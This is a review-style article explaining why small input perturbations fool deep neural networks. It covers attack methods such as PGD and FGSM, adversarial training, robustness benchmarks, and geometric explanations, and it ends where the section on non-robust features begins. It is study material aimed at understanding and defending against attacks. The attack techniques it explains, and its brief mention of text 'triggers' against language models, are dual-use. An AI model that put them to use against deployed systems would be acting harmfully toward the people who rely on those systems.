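# Why small input changes fool deep neural networks, and the part played by artefacts in training data

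## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must cover

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model err, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known cases come from image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a wombat once someone adds almost imperceptible noise.

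Most such classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts a network's parameters, often many millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported that tiny, well-chosen changes to the input make such networks fail, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers have since offered many explanations, but in March 2026 Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still called the origins of the phenomenon mysterious, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

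### The definition, and what a budget of 8/255 allows

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input (a list of numbers), $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the change the attacker adds. In essentials, the definition that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use is that $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

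$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use, so the allowed inputs form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and needs $f(x+\delta)=t$. The two most common norms in the literature are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single number in the input, and $\ell_2$, the straight-line length of the whole change.

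A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. That is about 3% of the range, a tiny change to a single pixel. But an image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 of these numbers, and the attacker can change all of them at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

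The formula doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Researchers assume that it will if the ball is small enough, and this is mostly true. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the assumption in a small study with human volunteers, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They estimated that people would score only about 90% on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels. For example, one attacked image of a horse no longer looks like a horse to people either.

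### Searching, measuring and training

The standard search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point inside the ball and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The attacker moves every value a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the budget back inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together.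 They took this as evidence that an attacker who has only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that rarer points with higher loss might exist.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which no permitted change produces an error:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

Researchers cannot try every $\delta$, so they report the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they ran. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one. Researchers usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, two of them refined versions of PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a response to years of improper measurement. Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness.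 On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this problem, one network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% after someone adapted the attack to it; another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Standard training fits a model to the data as they are. Adversarial training fits it to worst-case perturbed versions of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

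The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of examples, then updates the parameters using the perturbed examples. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the usual ten attack steps, this takes nine times as much compute as a normal training step.

### The first report and the facts to be explained

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as the problem of finding the smallest change $r$, in the $\ell_2$ norm, that makes $f(x+r)$ equal a label chosen in advance while keeping all pixel values valid. They solved it approximately with a general-purpose optimiser, and the attack worked for every network they studied and every image they tried. Later networks are also vulnerable. RobustBench's standardly trained baseline correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 0.0% of attacked ones at a budget of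 8/255. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the general claim in its title about convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition.

The attacker can also choose which error the network makes. Szegedy and colleagues altered correctly classified pictures of various things so that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified them all as ostriches. The average change in pixel values was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps.

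These changes look like faint noise to a person, but they cause a network to make far more errors than random noise does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of about 0.06 to make a network fail on every test image. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 2% to 3% of images. Even with random noise of standard deviation 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, the network classified about half of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and an explanation has to account for why directions that cause errors exist around practically every image.

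An adversarial example made for one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. The smallest changes that fooled one network fooled the others 5% to 26% of the time. Enlarging the changes to a size of 0.1 raised the error rates to between 96% and 98% for the two networks that shared training images, and to between 22% and 50% across the two halves. Random noise of that size caused error rates below 3%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called transfer across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples.

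Transfer is only partial, though, and an explanation must cover that too. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on unaltered images. Seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy with standard training. Neither an account in which all networks share exactly the same weakness nor one in which each network has its own fits these results.

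Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would almost never hit. They added that the pockets might nonetheless be dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every test image. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight main layers could amplify a change in its input. These limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000, though they noted that this is only an upper limit on the whole network's amplification. The idea of dense pockets, now mainly of historical interest, explains how a network can have high test accuracy and still fail next to every test image. It doesn't explain why networks trained on different pictures would have pockets in the same places, and Szegedy and colleagues conceded that they had no deep understanding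 of the matter.

Adversarial training is a partial remedy, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.8% under their hardest PGD attack, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 robust models from the leaderboard with standardly trained networks of the same or a similar design and still found average losses of clean accuracy between 3.5 points, on CIFAR-10 with a mild $\ell_2$ budget, and 17.5 points, on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. About half of those comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one; with exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports the same trade-off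 in small transformers (a type of network explained below), where adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of six-layer image classifiers and lowered their clean accuracy. An explanation of adversarial examples must therefore also cover why removing them reduces clean accuracy.

### Robust accuracy on images in 2025 and 2026

Progress since 2017 has been real but slow. The table lists the leading RobustBench entries as of April 2026, plus a 2025 result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) that is not on the leaderboard. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes, and its usual budget is half as big.

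| Test set and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training, RobustBench | 0.0% | 94.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Method of Mądry and colleagues, RobustBench | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top entry, RobustBench | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 95.76% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top entry, RobustBench | 42.66% | 75.22% |
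| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 44.07% | 82.45% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top entry, as given by Bunzel | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Wu and colleagues' figures and the ImageNet figure come from AutoAttack alone, so a more specialised attack might lower them. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The leaderboard also omits some results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, for a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images.

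More computing power alone will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the top CIFAR-10 entry, trained many networks of different sizes and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that, even on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, reaching the human level of about 90% with 2024 methods would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading chips. Their own record model had used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

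### Why text is different

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The model uses the result to compute a score for every possible next word or, in a classifier, for every class. Vision transformers, like the one Wu and colleagues trained, do the same with square patches of an image, and small pixel changes fool them too.

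Unlike an image model, a language model receives tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Stevinson and colleagues mention that the list for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has more than 128,000 entries. Because tokens are discrete, there is nothing a thirtieth of the way from "good" to "bad", and a small gradient step like those used in PGD lands at a point that corresponds to no text. Text also has no equivalent of the pixel norm used for images. Deleting the word "not" changes one token and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase may replace every token and preserve the meaning. A "small" change to text must therefore be either one that preserves the meaning, such as a synonym or a typing error, or one that is short, such as a trigger, a brief piece of text that changes a model's output on many different inputs. A trigger may be obvious gibberish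 that no reader could overlook. For these reasons, robust accuracy measured on text is not directly comparable with robust accuracy measured on images.

### What would show that something is a cause

Networks differ in many ways, and a property that accompanies vulnerability may be its cause, its effect or neither. To test whether it is a cause, researchers can change that property alone and see whether vulnerability changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) came close to doing this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered the training images to keep mainly the patterns that an adversarially trained network relied on, applied standard training to the new images, and got a network with good robust accuracy on the original test set. Only the data differed from ordinary training. They attribute vulnerability to non-robust features, which are patterns that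 predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Salvatore and colleagues have weaker evidence for a different property. For 18 networks, they estimated the dimension of the set of images that each network confidently assigns to a class, and found lower robust accuracy where the dimension was higher. But those networks also differed in other respects, and outside a simplified mathematical model the finding is a correlation.

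It also matters whether a proposed cause is meant to be sufficient or necessary. A sufficient cause produces adversarial examples whenever it is present, and a necessary cause is one they cannot occur without. An experimenter can show that a factor is sufficient by adding it to a setting that otherwise has no adversarial examples and finding that they appear. Showing that it is necessary is harder, because vulnerability must disappear whenever the factor is absent.

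More than one explanation of adversarial examples could be true, though researchers often argue as if only one could be. The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper suggests a single explanation, but its first footnote allows that adversarial examples may also arise in other ways. Stevinson and colleagues explicitly describe superposition, the representation of more concepts than a layer has dimensions, as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Salvatore and colleagues do claim a necessary condition for robustness, which is that the dimension of a network's classes must come down. All three claims could be true together. If several sufficient causes operate in the same network, removing one may leave it almost as easy to fool as before. That result would refute only the claim that the removed cause was necessary.

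## Linearity and the geometry of high-dimensional inputs

Several explanations of adversarial examples start from the large number of values that an attacker can change at once. One concerns the combined effect of many small changes, and another concerns how data spread out in high-dimensional spaces. A third, from 2026, concerns the size of the region of image space that a network assigns to each class.

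### How small changes add up

Early guesses about the cause blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. They began with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a change $\delta$ to the input $x$ gives the score

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta .$$

Suppose the attacker may change each of the $n$ input numbers by at most $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice is $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which adds $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. Every term then moves the score the same way, and the total shift is

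$$w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon m n ,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel value stays tiny, but the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less. If each number goes up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. When all weights have size $m$, this equals $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, so the aligned change shifts the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as noise does. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n=150{,}528$ numbers, which makes the ratio about 388. With weights of size 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per number, the aligned change shifts the score by 5.9 and random noise shifts it by about 0.015. Weights that vary in size lower the ratio, to about 310 if they follow a bell curve.

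Deep networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought them close enough for the argument to carry over. Engineers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make training easier. An example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If networks are nearly linear, a single step should be enough to fool them:

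$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in effect PGD with one full-sized step. On MNIST, with a large budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised a shallow linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network built from piecewise linear units misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. After training on images with random noise, the deeper network still had an error rate of 86% to 90% under FGSM. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny, isolated regions of the input space.

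They also tried a strongly non-linear model, a radial basis function network, which gives a confident answer only near a stored reference point. It still misclassified 55.4% of digits altered by FGSM, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions that resisted attack resulted in high training error.

The linear account also offers an explanation of transfer. If two models learn similar weights because they learned the same task, a change aligned with one set of weights is partly aligned with the other. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on adversarial digits made for the deeper network. When a linear classifier also misclassified a digit, it chose the same wrong class as that network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts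 for a significant part of transfer, though not all of it.

### Does a larger image make a network easier to fool?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument accounts for the growth of the attacker's contribution $w\cdot\delta$ with $n$, but not for the growth of the score $w\cdot x$ that the attacker has to overcome. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image is enlarged, the distance between the classes also grows, and the ratio of $w\cdot\delta$ to $w\cdot x$ stays constant.

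They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, once on ordinary MNIST images of 28 by 28 pixels and once on versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The change needed to make 99% of the test digits fail had an $\ell_2$ length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, an increase close to that in the images' width. The altered digits looked equally distorted at both sizes, even though the larger images had more than fifty times as many dimensions.

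They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Every image was random noise on its left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

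But the objection assumes that the weights match what distinguishes the classes. If the weights have little to do with the content of the image, the terms of $w\cdot x$ partly cancel, as random noise does, while the attacker's terms still add up. Networks start training in exactly this condition, with random weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out the consequence. To a first approximation, an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget raises the loss by

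$$\Delta L\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 ,$$

the budget times the summed sizes of all the gradient's entries. Standard practice gives the initial weights a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. A typical gradient entry then has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $n$ of them sum to about $\sqrt{n}$. This corrects Goodfellow and colleagues, who had expected growth in proportion to $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the result for untrained ReLU networks of many designs, but not for residual networks, a widely used type with connections that skip layers.

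They then tested whether this growth with $\sqrt{n}$ persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on the size, but the gradients and the vulnerability still grew with $\sqrt{n}$. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it.

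Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) reached a compatible result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They replaced each MNIST pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to image size, stays the same. Standardly trained networks became much easier to fool on the larger images, but adversarially trained networks tolerated changes that grew in proportion to image size, as the theorem predicts. Tanay and Griffin were thus right that extra dimensions need not make a problem harder. Input dimension still contributes to vulnerability, but only through the way people initialise and train deep networks.

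Researchers have also disputed the premise that networks are nearly linear around an image. A ReLU network divides the input space into many regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as falsifying the linear explanation. Salvatore and colleagues add that if networks were linear, PGD's repeated steps would work no better than a single step, but in practice they do.

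Neither point refutes the linear explanation. A path can cross many regions without its slope changing much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across several training methods, even under attacks with many steps. But their budget in that experiment was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. Linearity is a good approximation for very small changes, but probably a worse one at 8/255.

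### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed another explanation, which they call boundary tilting. Real images occupy only a thin part of image space, called the data manifold. The images can be pictured as points on a sheet of paper, with one class on the left half and the other on the right. A flat boundary that cuts the sheet down the middle separates the classes perfectly, whether it stands upright or leans until it almost touches the paper. But when it leans that far, a short step off the sheet is enough to move an image across it.

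Tilting the boundary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. For data with a variance of 1 along one direction and a millionth of that along another, Tanay and Griffin calculated that only 0.2% of the points change class when the boundary's lean towards the low-variance direction goes from 10% to 90% of a right angle. By the same geometry, the distance from a typical point to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was. Further tilting can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data.

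Real images have many such directions. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) compares two regions of the MNIST image space, each cut off by a flat boundary. The region cut off along a direction in which the digits vary a great deal contained 1% of the images and was on average 6.5 units from an image. The region cut off along a low-variance direction contained only about 0.01% of the images but was on average 0.084 units away. A classifier that erred only in the second region would look nearly perfect on a test set, but very small changes to an image could fool it.

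Tanay and Griffin traced excessive tilting to overfitting. With a strong penalty on large weights, their linear classifiers resembled one that assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilted along low-variance directions to fit individual training images. Some tilting improves accuracy, and they considered only the tilting beyond that point useless. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

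Boundary tilting explains why random noise rarely fools a classifier, because a random change seldom points straight at the boundary. But the mathematics covers linear classifiers, whereas deep networks have curved boundaries. Tilting can explain the transfer of adversarial examples only if the boundaries of separately trained networks tilt in the same directions, which the geometry alone doesn't guarantee.

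### On and off the data manifold

Adversarial examples may lie off the data manifold, where the network saw no training images and behaves arbitrarily. Several groups built defences on this idea, some of which move an input back towards the manifold before classifying it. Shafahi and colleagues describe how attackers later broke at least one of these defences, which used a generative model (a model that produces images).

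With photographs, nobody knows exactly where the manifold is, so Gilmer and colleagues tested the claim on artificial data. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point came from, and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD but rescaled the point after every step to keep it on its sphere, so every point the attack visited was a legitimate input with a known label.

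The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance to an error was 0.18, although the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples are on the manifold by construction. According to Salvatore and colleagues, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) also found adversarial examples on the manifold for images. An adversarial example therefore does not have to be off the manifold, although leaving the manifold may well make one easier to find.

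### How a rare error can be close to everything

In the sphere experiment, errors were too rare to appear among 20 million test points, yet they were close to almost all of those points. Concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces, explains this. In such a space, any region that contains a fixed share of the data, even 1%, can lie within a short distance of nearly all the rest.

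On a high-dimensional sphere, even a small error region lies close to most points. Suppose the region is a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface. On an ordinary globe, this cap extends from the pole down to a latitude of about 79 degrees, so most places are far from it. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, because any single coordinate of a random point has a typical size of only $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. The cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10 to contain 1% of that surface. Its edge is then some 6 degrees from the equator, and almost every point on the sphere is near it. Mathematicians have proved that among all error regions of a given size, a cap has the largest average distance to the rest of the sphere, so a region of any other shape is at least as close on average.

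Gilmer and colleagues used this to show that any classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Networks of three quite different designs came close to this limit, so their errors were already about as far away on average as their accuracy allowed, and the only effective defence on this problem is to make fewer errors.

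Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general theorem. Each class $c$ has its own probability density on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions. Let $V_c$ be the highest value of that density, as a multiple of the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of the sphere. If $x$ is a random point from that class, then with probability at least

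$$1-V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\varepsilon^2\right)$$

either the classifier gets $x$ wrong, or some point within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, measured along the sphere, receives a different label.

The proof is short:

1. The part of the sphere that the classifier does not label $c$ covers at least half of it.
2. Widen that part by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. By an old result called the isoperimetric inequality, the widened part is at least as large as a widened half-sphere.
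3. A widened half-sphere misses at most a share $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,\exp(-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2)$ of the surface. Only points in the missed share are safe from attack.
4. The class can place at most $V_c$ times that share of its probability there.

For a class spread evenly over a sphere in 500 dimensions, with $V_c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, at least 94.8% of points are misclassified or open to attack. The theorem holds for every classifier, regardless of its architecture or training. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives similar limits for data from a smooth generative model and proves that some of the resulting perturbations transfer between accurate classifiers.

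These results shift the question from why networks have adversarial examples to why they make any errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. It classifies perfectly if all 500 of its shape coefficients fall within a certain range. With unlimited training data, all 500 fell within the range and no adversarial examples remained. With a million training points, 325 were outside it, although the estimated error rate was only about $10^{-20}$. Other proposed explanations are a shortage of data and the "law of robustness", which concerns how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy labels smoothly.

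### Do real images concentrate in this way?

The weak premise is that the data are well spread out. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the bound with $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives no guarantee once $V_c$ exceeds about seven million. A class that is evenly spread except that 23 of its coordinates are always positive already has a $V_c$ of $2^{23}$, or 8.4 million. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which confines the images far more than this.

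Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged the problem. Their version of the theorem for a cube of pixel values, which is closer to real images, also gives hardly any guarantee for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the most common kind. But they found signs that the spread of the data matters. CIFAR-10 images and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have almost the same number of dimensions, yet CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

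Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the premise on real datasets. They defined

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\min\big\{\text{share of images within }\varepsilon\text{ of }E\;:\;E\text{ contains at least a share }\alpha\text{ of the images}\big\}.$$

A classifier that errs on a share $\alpha$ of unaltered images must err on at least a share $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ of attacked ones. If $h$ is close to 1, robustness is impossible. To estimate $h$, they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error region $E$, and measured the share of test images within $\varepsilon$ of it. The table compares the results with the best trained networks of the time, from Mądry and colleagues for the $\ell_\infty$ budgets and from Schott and colleagues for the $\ell_2$ budget.

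| Test set and budget | Error region: before and after widening | Trained network: errors before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

The network comes near the estimated limit only in the first row. The estimates were also too pessimistic. Mahloujifar and colleagues had found that an error region of about 6% on CIFAR-10 grew to 18%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans searched instead among regions with a single flat boundary and brought the figure below 7% in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies about 6% of unaltered images and 26% of attacked ones, so concentration cannot explain most of its remaining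 vulnerability.

However, there may be no learning method that can produce a classifier that errs only in an error region chosen on paper. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) criticises the method for choosing this region because it ignores labels, so the region need not resemble the mistakes a real classifier makes. The true limit could therefore be lower than 93%. Even so, the evidence is against concentration as the main cause, at least on these benchmarks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that concentration probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

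Human vision also suggests that photographs are not concentrated enough to make robustness impossible. The theorems apply to any imperfect classifier, including a person, so if photographs were that concentrated, people would be easy to fool too. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attacks were computed against networks. Changes optimised against a human observer might do more damage, but nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system. The correct labels also come from human judgement, so some human errors are not counted.

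### Class regions that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is to blame, but they mean the dimension of what the network accepts as a member of a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as the set of all inputs that it assigns to $c$ with high confidence,

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\},$$

where $D$ is the number of input values and $p_0$ is normally 0.9. This is a property of the input space, unlike superposition, which concerns directions inside the network. To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise, follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in $c$, and stop as soon as it passes 0.9.

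They measure dimension mainly by the participation ratio. Compute the covariance matrix of the samples, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ give the variance along each of $D$ perpendicular directions. Then

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio is exactly $k$ if $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real images of a class, it was about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for those images. The gap was wider on ImageNet, with over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for the photographs.

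Large class regions also occur in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions rather than to assign labels from a fixed list. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that matched a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" twice as strongly as real photographs typically match a simple caption. The samples looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000. Images sampled for a caption of random letters had the same participation ratio.

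To connect dimension with fragility, they modelled a class region as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2 ,$$

where $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, and it shrinks steadily as $d$ rises. The second is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point. With $D=3{,}072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension.

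The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. A budget of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image allows a squared distance of at most about 3, so a class region at a squared distance of 50 would be too far away to reach. Once $d$ is close to $D$, the first term almost vanishes and the distance depends almost entirely on the radius. For example, a small ball has full dimension, but most points are far from it.

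The test on real networks used 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them adversarially trained. Salvatore and colleagues found that lower dimension went with higher robust accuracy. They also found that the squared distance from a noise image to the class region was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Distances from real images were slightly shorter but followed a similar pattern. Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above that of real images. In one of them, samples from the classes with the lowest dimension (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses) were recognisable as animals, whereas samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise.

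It is less clear whether dimension causes fragility or describes it. Strictly speaking, every non-empty class region has the full 3,072 dimensions, because confidence changes continuously and any image just inside the region has neighbours that are also inside. Networks differ in how widely the samples spread, and that depends on the sampling method. Random noise already has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. If a network is so fragile that a minute change to noise produces 90% confidence, the search stops at once and the samples are still almost pure noise. A high participation ratio would then be a result of fragility. The two correlations also overlap, since a search that ends close to its starting point preserves the dimension of the noise.

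The confidence threshold may exaggerate the contrast. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on ordinary images, but robust ones are only 60% to 70% confident when they classify a test image correctly. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many images that a robust network classifies correctly, which makes the network's class regions look smaller.

Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks specifically to lower the dimension of its class regions. If researchers trained a network to do this without adversarial training and its robust accuracy rose, they would have good evidence that dimension affects robustness.

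## Non-robust features, or useful patterns that a small change can reverse

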